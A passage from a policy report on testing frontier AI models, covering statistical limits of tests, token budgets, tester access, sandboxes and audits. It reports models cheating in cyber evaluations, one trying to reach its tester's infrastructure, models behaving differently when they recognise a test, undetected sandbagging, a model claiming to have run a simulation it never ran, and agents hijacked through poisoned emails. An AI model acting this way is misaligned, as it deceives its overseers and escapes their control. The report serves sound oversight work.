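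Most cases fall in between. A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 attempts count as about 17 independent ones, and the bound is about 16 per cent.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, which allows for this clustering. This is good advice for mixed results but useless when every result is the same. For example, resampling a list of failures produces only failures, so the method would report no uncertainty.

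Even 3,000 independent failed attempts would be evidence only about the kind of attempt the tester made. A real attacker may have skills the tester lacked and can also spend more.

### Capability depends on the computing budget

Most tests of agents stop after a fixed number of tokens. In July 2026 AISI published evidence on how much these limits affect results. AISI raised the limits and recorded how many tasks the models had solved at each token count.

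The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. McFadyen and colleagues added results from AISI's cyber tests, including 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Ten models attempted these tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

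According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved around 8 per cent of the cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. All ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit, so even tests with these generous budgets gave only a lower bound on what the models could do. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

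AISI also estimated the models' time horizon, which here means the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, the time horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a government restricted any model with a time horizon above eight hours, the same model would be unrestricted when tested with the smaller budget and restricted when tested with the larger one. A legal threshold that doesn't specify the token budget leaves the tester to decide which models the law covers.

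Extra computing did not help everywhere. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. On one software benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 percentage points. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, where it can run an exploit and see whether it works.

In the cyber tests, the testers told models when they had found the right answer. This may have raised the scores, although a real intruder usually finds out too. The researchers used simple, general methods, so an attacker with specialised tools might get more from the same model.

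### Cheating in the tests

More computing gives a model more chances to solve a task, but also more chances to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, also from July, reports that every model AISI checked had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the task, such as looking up the solution online or attacking a computer that is not the target. An action can count as cheating even if the model did not mean to deceive anyone.

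AISI used another language model to read the full record of each attempt and flag cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then compared the monitor's findings with cases people had found by hand. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to figures The Decoder took from AISI's chart. These rates are lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the way developers train models matters more than capability.

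In one case AISI set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually tried to reach AISI's testing infrastructure through an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, successful cheating has not inflated those results.

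METR (2026), an independent American group that measures what AI agents can do, had more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
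| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved the task without the shortcut, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the estimates robust.

It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but a trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it.

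### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because the situation looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with AISI researchers, examined whether 12 models could distinguish 413 records of models being tested from 333 records of models in real use. The score was how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

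A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. Some of the best evidence that models do act on it comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. The model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result suggests that it affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

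Other results are less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39 per cent of the others. But the dangers may have been more obvious in the episodes that made it suspect a test, and the study found no systematic effect of such suspicion on outcomes. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

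Studies that rely on what a model writes to identify test awareness may underestimate its effect. As *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When this happens, the episode is counted as unaware, which makes the aware and unaware groups look more alike than they are.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how much a test could mislead by changing a model's behaviour. A model schemes (covertly pursues its own ends) in 5 per cent of test cases, and the safety limit is 10 per cent. If the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25 per cent, so the model passes the test even though it exceeds the limit. Running the test another thousand times would estimate the 5 per cent rate more precisely but would not correct for the suppression.

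One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Regulators should want evaluators to be free to do this, because a mandate that required a pass or fail by a fixed date would push them to report a result they did not believe.

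In capability tests, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors and found that it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This does not show that Astra sandbags without being pushed. Anthropic had a grader model check 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1's capability tests and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI's result suggests that such checks can miss sandbagging.

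### Why absence is harder to show than presence

These problems support a general argument about what tests can establish:

1. One genuine success shows that a model can do something.
2. To show that it cannot, a tester would have to rule out every prompt, tool, budget and version of the task that might bring the ability out.
3. Nobody can try them all, and people keep inventing new ones.
4. So a test can show that a capability is present, but not that it is absent.

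Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated attack. If its true success rate was 10 per cent, there was a 35 per cent chance that all ten attempts would fail, and AISI and CAISI would have seen no successes from a model that was capable of the attack.

Cheating or generous marking can produce a false success. A tester can check for these faults in the record of a success, but has no record of the attempts that nobody made.

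A model's failures are informative, because a model that cannot do the simple parts of an attack almost certainly cannot do the whole. In 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which make the case that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities, but that case was easier to make then. By March 2026, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the best models frequently completed apprentice-level tasks and occasionally completed ones that call for ten years' experience. To argue that those models lack a capability, testers now have to rely on failures at hard tasks, which are weaker evidence.

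### Can better testing make up for it?

One reply is to leave a safety margin by starting restrictions well before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic did something similar when it treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help a novice. But the margin might have to be very large. When AISI used a bigger budget, its estimate of the time horizon rose sevenfold. AISI had earlier estimated, with small budgets, that the horizon on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold margin would mean restricting models about 13 months early. Such early restrictions may be acceptable for preventing help with biological weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic, but they would be hard to defend for ordinary coding.

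Repeated testing reduces the role of luck, particularly if each round uses new tasks. It can also reveal that a later update has changed the model. It helps much less with errors that every round shares, such as a budget that is too small or a setting that the model recognises as a test. Tests by two institutes using different methods would be more useful than one institute repeating its own test.

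Stronger elicitation addresses the problem more directly. In the cyber exercise that led to its summer incident, AISI tried to match the conditions a capable attacker would have. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that adding more computing no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. A claim that a model cannot do something is more believable if performance levels off across several methods, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that a plateau may reflect the test's design rather than the model's limits.

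Strong elicitation needs secure facilities, because AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions against real people under these conditions. It also measures a system that differs from the public product.

Evidence from a model's internal activity could eventually help most, because it doesn't depend on the model's outward behaviour. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in ordinary language. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 claimed to have run a simulation, but the tool's description of its internal state indicated that it "never actually ran it". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises another experiment, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests. They could make it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity.

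But these methods cannot yet certify that a model lacks a capability. Anthropic applied its tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the tool was used more to explain suspicious cases than to search for hidden ones. A Claude model did much of the investigating, and the descriptions can be wrong. The work also requires access to the model's internals, which many outside testers don't have.

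### Which decisions a result can carry

A verified success is enough to justify adding safeguards, limiting who can use a model or delaying its release during an investigation. The evidence is direct, and officials can reverse any of these steps that turn out to be mistaken. A failure of the safeguards can justify the same steps, even if nobody knows exactly how capable the model is.

A successful test shows that a model has a capability, but officials need to compare the model with others available to learn whether restricting it would keep that capability from anyone. Fable 5 wrote the exploit code that worried officials in June, but so did every other model Anthropic tried.

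A clean result can support a limited initial release. A regulator could reasonably allow one if the model failed certain tasks within a stated budget and number of attempts, and if the developer also had safeguards, watched for misuse and could withdraw the model. The test would then be one part of the case for release, and the regulator would have a chance to correct a mistake.

A clean test result cannot by itself justify declaring a model safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The problem is most serious for a developer that plans to publish a model's weights. Because publication is irreversible, the decision depends most heavily on evidence that a dangerous capability is absent, and tests are worst at providing that kind of evidence.

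## The infrastructure a testing mandate needs

A public body needs seven things before it can carry out a testing mandate:

| What it needs | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Running the tests, and seeing more than a customer can |
| Computing | Making enough attempts, with a large enough budget for each |
| Isolated test environments | Letting a model attack something without reaching real computers |
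| Sequestered test data | Asking questions the model did not meet in training |
| Evaluation software | Running a test the same way each time and keeping a record |
| Cleared experts | Using classified knowledge to design tests and judge the answers |
| Rules for handling results | Settling in advance who learns of a finding, and when |

A legislature can give a public body access to AI systems and write the rules for test results. The body then has to buy, build or hire the rest of what it needs for testing, which usually takes longer than passing a law.

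### Levels of access

The most detailed study of access and theft is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The study uses a three-level scale.

With *black-box* access, a tester sends prompts to the model and reads its answers. This can show what the model does and where its safeguards fail, but not why. If the model gets a virology question wrong, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it. Even this access carries some risk of theft through distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains a copy on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models.

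*Grey-box* access adds some of the model's workings, such as its raw reasoning and the probability it gives to each possible next word. The tester may also get to fine-tune the model (train it further) and read the developer's own test results. Fine-tuning can remove the model's tendency to refuse requests, so the tester can better estimate the most it can do. A thief with this access would get better material for distillation and learn something about how the developer trained the model.

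*White-box* access covers the weights, the activity inside the network, the training data and internal records, such as the security design. A tester can then look for signs that the model recognises a test. Hurel and colleagues think this level probably gives the most accurate assessments. It also exposes the developer to the most risk, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

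A mandate can require individual kinds of access from these levels without requiring everything in a level. A regulator who wants to know whether a company ignored its own red team needs the company's records, not its weights. A tester can learn a lot just by querying a version of the model without safeguards, and AISI does much of its work this way. The law should therefore name the access that each kind of test needs. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so developers and evaluators have to argue about what it means each time.

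### The RUSI matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, mainly through three workshops in late 2025, and rated how far each type of access contributes to each security risk. These are some of the ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Copying the method | Tampering | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | Not rated | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | High |
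| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

"High" means that an attack would be much harder without this access, not that an attack is likely. The experts rated the risks without estimating how often they occur, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative.

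The matrix shows that risk does not simply rise with the level of access. Fine-tuning belongs to the middle level, but the ability to change a model has the worst ratings overall, because an intruder could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. A developer can remove most of that danger by giving the tester a separate copy. Evaluation results are also sensitive, though less obviously than the weights. A list of working jailbreaks is valuable to an attacker, and an employee can leak it by sharing the wrong folder.

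Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in stressing the dangers of access. But the paper argues for more outside evaluation, and the accompanying summary recommends that security concerns not impede it. A more important limit for governments is that the study covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not regulators. A state laboratory can call on its country's security services for protection, but it would be a more attractive target if it held models from several companies.

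Most of the recommended controls are familiar from ordinary computer security. The developer can keep the weights in a sealed environment where testers can work but cannot export anything. Passwords should expire when the evaluation ends, and both sides should be able to review logs of the work.

Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review the pattern of a tester's queries to catch attempts to copy the model. This could damage the test, because a developer who reads the queries also learns the questions and could train the next model on them. Ideally, the test would run without giving the tester the weights or showing the developer the questions. Researchers believe this is technically possible, but few evaluations work that way yet.

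### Fitting 3,000 attempts into 30 days

As the previous section explained, a tester needs about 3,000 independent failures to rule out a success rate above 0.1 per cent. Suppose each attempt is a simulated cyber attack that takes ten hours:

3,000 attempts × 10 hours = 30,000 machine-hours

30 days × 24 hours = 720 hours for each environment

30,000 ÷ 720 ≈ 41.7

The tester needs 42 test environments running day and night without a fault, which is not hard to rent. But that number only covers one test of one version of the model, and it leaves no time to set up the test or study the results. If setting up takes ten days and writing the report takes five, the tester has 15 days left and needs 84 environments. If the developer fixes the model and delivers a new version on day 20, the tester needs 125 environments to repeat the whole test by day 30.

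The environments also cost far less than the hardware that runs the model, since they only hold the simulated network. For a closed model, the developer normally owns that hardware. At AISI's highest limit, the test would use 300 billion tokens, or about 116,000 every second for a month. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a single test would cost $300,000, or 3 per cent of CAISI's reported annual budget.

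People then have to check the records for cheating and errors. At 15 minutes per record, which is quick for ten hours of activity, checking 3,000 records would take about five people working full time for the month. Software can sort the records first, but it does not replace human review.

A fixed window like the 30 days in the American review is long enough to find a common ability. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in the first 100 is over 99 per cent, and 42 environments can finish 100 attempts in 30 hours. Ruling out a rare ability takes much longer, and 30 days is enough only if the tester has the equipment, staff and test ready on the first day.

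A sensible rule would start the testing period when the tester has a working version, and extend it if the developer changes the model substantially. Otherwise a developer could shorten the test by delivering late. If time still runs out, the tester should report what conclusions the completed attempts support. For instance, after 900 independent failures, the tester can rule out a success rate above roughly 0.33 per cent, and officials can decide whether that limit is low enough.

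### Keeping the model inside the test

During evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from several developers reached systems outside their tests. There were cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and eWeek reports another in which a Meta model reached an outside service after a configuration mistake. The security company Irregular was running that test, so the failures were not limited to tests run by developers or governments.

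Test facilities normally rely on a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a model can run code without affecting anything outside it. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from AISI, distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limiting the tools a model may use, stopping it from breaking into the computer that hosts the test, and controlling its connections to other networks. The program that runs the test stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. For the riskiest tests, AISI provides separate virtual machines, which imitate whole computers and isolate the model more strongly.

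Isolation has a cost, because a real attacker can use the internet. A tester who cuts the model off may underestimate it. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose in the tests that went wrong, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that no model escaped from its sandbox. A stronger sandbox would therefore not have prevented the incident. AISI drew three lessons for its facilities:

- Staff should have to justify internet access for each test, and limit what the model can reach.
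- Monitoring should follow a test while it runs and be able to block an action. AISI's general security monitoring had noticed the activity only after the fact.
- Test designers should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and check that the task can be solved as intended.

Security technologist Bruce Schneier called these lessons "good" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They are also fairly basic, which suggests that testers had not updated their precautions as models improved. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access, which had been acceptable with earlier models.

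AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it made the changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation work at the end of September, about two months after the incident. A 30-day review could have started and finished during that pause. A government that gives its tester a deadline needs either a second facility or a rule that suspends the deadline while testing is paused.

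### NIST's sequestered tests

A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested. Sequestered test data prevent this, provided someone trustworthy keeps them. NIST began offering this service in July 2026 through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which is separate from CAISI's tests of frontier models.

In AITE, data providers volunteer an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, with a meaningful task to perform on it, and model providers volunteer models for testing. A hospital with unpublished scans could learn how well the leading models read them without giving the scans to any AI company, and the companies would see how their models compare with their rivals' on new data.

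NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tasks. In each, the model receives text and images and answers in text.

| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to control quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Helping to check where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

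Mean squared error squares each mistake before averaging, so one large error counts for more than several small ones, which makes sense for a delicate instrument. The average error rate is simpler, and 10,000 independent trials make it fairly precise. If a model got 5 per cent of them wrong, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points.

A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms, weighted by how much each matters. In its usual form, the cost is:

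(cost of a miss × miss rate × share of images with an event) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate × share without one)

Suppose one image in 100 shows an event and a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. A model that misses half the events and never raises a false alarm has an average weighted error of 0.05 per image. Another that catches every event but raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the other images scores almost the same. A fire service might strongly prefer the second model, so setting the weights is a decision about public safety as well as a technical one.

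The programme is still small. AITE launched with three tests and results from a single model, according to a road map NIST (2026) published on 24 July. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, at a pace that depends on capacity and how many people take part. Until then, NIST's *FAQs* warn, a score on these tasks should not be expected to hold for new ones.

AITE would need changes before it could serve a mandate. It tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which suits research but not a review with a deadline. NIST publishes the results with the name of the organisation that submitted the model, so a developer who expects a poor score can choose not to submit one. NIST protects the data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but not secret material, so questions based on classified weapons research would have to be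 kept elsewhere.

Secret questions also become less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who submits many versions of a model can use the scores to gradually adjust it to the test. A public body therefore needs a supply of new questions and a limit on resubmissions.

### Inspect and the software around it

Until recently, most evaluation teams wrote their own software. This wasted time and made results hard to compare, because two teams could give the same model different tools or score the same answer differently. AISI released its platform, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. Researchers use it to define multi-step tasks, run them on different models, score the answers and keep a full log.

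Inspect has spread widely. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to the main program and over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a British evaluation company, dropped its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its platform on Inspect. AISI has also helped CAISI adopt the sandboxing tools.

In 2026 AISI followed this with an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure behind its tests. The guide covers isolation, a controlled connection to the companies' models that records each call and its cost, the researchers' workspace, and enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models. A new institute can save money by copying much of this, but it still has to pay for the machines and the people who run them.

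Sharing the software has drawbacks. An error in a common scoring program could mislead several institutes at once, and their matching results would look like confirmation. The ready-made evaluations mostly use open benchmarks, so developers can train on them. Models may also learn to recognise a test from the platform's recurring features. Institutes can reduce these problems by sharing the software but not their questions, and by varying the settings.

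### The Centre for AI Measurement

Good software can repeat a measurement exactly even when the measurement is badly defined. The UK Centre for AI Measurement, at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), is supposed to improve the definitions. NPL is Britain's national measurement institute, and its work includes maintaining the standards for units such as the second and the kilogram.

The contract for the centre is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs for four years from April 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The department awarded it to NPL without a competition. The centre is to speed up the creation of new testing tools, research good practice and performance measures, help companies develop and check assurance products, and coordinate the sharing of knowledge. It is also part of the government's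 fund for AI assurance.

NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* schedules the opening event for 10 November 2026. The centre's methods are to cover defining what a test measures and quantifying the uncertainty in the result. This matters for results such as AISI's time horizons, which depend so much on the token budget that they are hard to interpret without it.

The centre is not equivalent to AISI, because its contract gives it no access to unreleased models and no duty to test them, and its budget of about £2.6 million a year is 4 per cent of AISI's. The money could still be well spent if other testers adopt the centre's methods, but it is too early to tell because the centre has published little.

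### Cleared experts and rules for results

A biologist without security clearance may not know which step in making a weapon is the hard one, and a weapons specialist may not know how to get the best work out of a model. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, so a testing organization has to bring weapons specialists and people skilled with models together in a secure building. This need is one of the better arguments for state testing, and AISI counts the use of national security knowledge among the advantages of state evaluators. Such teams are hard to expand because clearance takes time and companies pay more than the state. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against spreading them over too many jobs.

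The tester should agree the rules for sharing results before the test starts, while nobody knows whom the rules will favour. If testers find a new jailbreak, the developer needs the details within hours to fix it, ministers need to know how serious it is, and the public should probably be told later. Hurel and colleagues recommend a deadline, set in hours, for telling the developer about a dangerous capability, and a contractual duty to report security breaches.

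They also recommend that contracts require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. This protects the developer's secrets, but a public body may need the records later to defend a decision or find out why a test missed something, so sealing them for a fixed period would be better. The developer should get enough of the evidence to contest a bad finding, which Anthropic said it did not get in June.

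### Who pays?

Taxpayers now fund most public testing, including AISI and the Centre for AI Measurement. This keeps testers independent of the companies, but their budgets depend on politics, and the public pays to examine products that earn private profits. Developers already contribute in kind. Anthropic, for example, promised the US government computing power for its research. This is convenient for the tester, but the company can also limit the computing power it supplies, and testing with less computing power tends to make its model look safer.

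A compulsory levy would be a better way to fund a compulsory test. Each large developer would pay into a public fund under a published formula, and the tester would spend the money without asking the company. The payment should not depend on the result or on the developer's choice of tester. Small developers should be exempt, because even one test at $300,000 would be a serious expense for them. However, a small country would find it hard to collect the levy from a foreign company.

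### Should small states pool their facilities?

A small state gains little from building a complete copy of AISI. Much of the cost is fixed, since a secure building, a monitoring team and a set of classified tests cost about the same whether the institute tests three models a year or thirty. Separate institutes would also compete for the same few specialists. And if each institute wanted a copy of the model weights, every extra facility would be another place they could be stolen from.

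The European Union already pools some of this work through its AI Office, which can test general-purpose models on behalf of 27 countries. The international network of institutes is a looser arrangement, with no common laboratory. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including Kenya and Singapore, and reports that they completed their first guide to best practice in July.

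The main objection to a shared laboratory is that its partners would depend on the host. Britain has one of the strongest institutes in the world, yet it lost early access to some American models for 17 days in the autumn because of a request from the White House. A small state relying on a shared laboratory could lose access because of a dispute between two other governments. The host might also withhold classified findings from its partners, and a security failure like AISI's would stop testing for all of them.

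It still makes sense to pool testing for dangerous capabilities in frontier models, because the results are much the same in every country. The agreement should give each member a right to the results and provide a second site in another country. But a shared laboratory could not tell a member whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice in that member's language, or whether an AI agent is safe on that member's electricity network. Each state needs a few people of its own to do this testing, and open software such as Inspect makes it affordable. The same people could read the shared laboratory's reports critically, which a government without its own testers would struggle to do.

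## Independent assurance: audit, certification and accreditation

Even a government with its own laboratory can test only a small share of the AI products on sale. It can get more of them assessed by private assessors, either by requiring assessment by law, as the EU does for some high-risk systems, or by buying only products that have passed an assessment. Officials then have to check the assessors, but there are far fewer assessors than products. Britain has begun by trying to improve its assessors, while the United Arab Emirates has opened a laboratory that tests products and awards a national mark.

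### From standard to certificate

Suppose the developer of the electricity utility's maintenance agent wants a certificate to show its customers. It chooses a standard and hires an assessor, who checks whether the agent or the company meets the standard and, if so, issues a certificate. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks the assessor. A utility that accepts the certificate relies on all of this work, and a fault in any part of it can make the certificate worthless.

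A vague standard can weaken assurance. If it only requires developers to test for security weaknesses "as appropriate", a developer who tests with ten poisoned emails complies as fully as one who tests with 10,000. The UK government also worries that certifying assessment methods too early would suggest an expert consensus that does not yet exist.

A standard is useful only if assessors can apply it. Auditing a company's management of AI takes technical, legal, ethical and industry knowledge that one person rarely has, according to *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales. British assessors told the government that they struggle to hire people with this knowledge. Their tools may also be poor, which can lead even an honest assessor to issue an unsound certificate. The government's roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum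 report that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

A genuine certificate may cover only an old version of the agent, and slow procedures make this more likely. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that many firms did not take part because of the cost, and that approval took six months to a year on average. An AI product can change several times in that time.

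Accreditation applies only to named activities. A firm accredited to certify management systems might also sell AI model tests that no accreditation body has examined, and a customer who sees the accreditation logo could easily assume that it covers both. Accreditation is also limited by the standards available for assessing the assessors, which are few and narrow.

### A certified company with an unsafe product

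The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard requires policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and a way to correct faults. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not any particular model or product. In September 2025 UKAS was still running a pilot to accredit the bodies that issue the certificate. ICAEW describes a newer standard that sets rules for those bodies on skills, independence and confidentiality.

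Suppose the maintenance agent's developer holds this certificate. Its policy requires staff to test every new version against prompt injection and lets them release it if no more than 5 per cent of the attacks succeed. They send the latest version 1,000 poisoned emails, and 30 of them (3 per cent) get it to try to reach the control network, so they file the result and release the agent. The certifier's auditor samples the file and finds that staff ran the test, recorded the result and followed the rule, so the company keeps its certificate.

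The utility then repeats the test with its own limit of one success in 1,000, and the agent fails. The utility is right to be strict, because at a success rate of 3 per cent, and if the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 such emails would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

Nobody cheated in this example, since ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit for prompt injection, though a good auditor might have asked why the developer chose 5 per cent. The certificate still has some value, because a company that records its failures is more likely to repair them and the utility can ask to see the records. But the utility also needs a test of the version it is buying, with the permissions it plans to grant.

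### Auditing the whole developer

A product test can mislead by giving a good result for one product when the danger lies elsewhere in the company. Mainly for this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, recommends that outside auditors examine frontier developers as whole organisations.

The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, they would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. They would examine the computing hardware and how managers make decisions, as well as the models.

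The paper warns against an "abstraction error", which means judging the whole company from one part of it. An auditor might approve the public chatbot and never learn of an internal model with wider permissions. The chatbot may also change after the audit, for example if an engineer loosens a filter. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and securing the public interface does not protect model weights on a poorly defended server.

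The four proposed levels of assurance differ in what they cost and in what they would still miss:

| Level | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | $300,000 to $600,000 | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2: moderate | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
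| 3: high | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. The paper recommends the lowest level as a minimum for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level.

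In a level 1 audit, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without verifying them, so it suits a regulator who trusts the developer but worries about honest mistakes. A regulator who suspects that a company is hiding a model would need at least level 3, which the paper described as very difficult at the time.

A shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle to audits than money. For a developer at California's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Many of the people who are qualified also own shares in the companies they would audit. The paper suggests training academics, including graduate students, and letting unaccredited specialists do limited technical work under a lead auditor.

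It also argues that private firms should do most of the auditing, under public supervision, because governments struggle to keep experts and because one institution should not hold all the power over AI oversight. Some of the contributors work for organisations that could expect business from this, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. The argument about expertise is still sound for ordinary audits, but it is weaker for weapons risks, where the state has the classified knowledge. The paper accepts that level 4 would probably need government involvement.

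If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would make voluntary audits somewhat stronger, because a developer could no longer keep a clean report by withholding unfavorable records, though it could still decline to hire an auditor.

### Carnegie Mellon's prototype

Most organisations that use AI need something cheaper than a frontier audit. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a prototype for them with four parts:

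- A chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea for the system to monitoring it in use
- Interview questions for everyone involved, including managers, developers, users and people the system affects
- A scoring guide that rates both the process and its results against good practice
- A template for the final report, adapted from business accounting, with recommendations for improvement

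For the maintenance agent, the interviews would include the dispatchers who receive its work orders, because they may know about faults that are missing from the developer's files.

The researchers carried out the document-tagging and housing trials themselves. They report that the process worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need some freedom to adapt it and that the timing of an assessment matters.

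These results are encouraging for a first version, but a method's inventors are likely to be its most skilful and sympathetic users. The paper defines effectiveness as a causal link between using the process and getting the desired result, such as finding a fault. Two trials are weak evidence of such a link, because a competent assessor with an ordinary checklist might have found the same faults. A useful next step would be to have several assessors who had no part in designing the method apply it to the same system and see whether they agree.

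The prototype is also based on the assumption that a better process leads to a better system, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. ISO/IEC 42001 certification depends on much the same assumption, which is plausible but may not hold in cases like the maintenance agent.

### Britain's plan for a market

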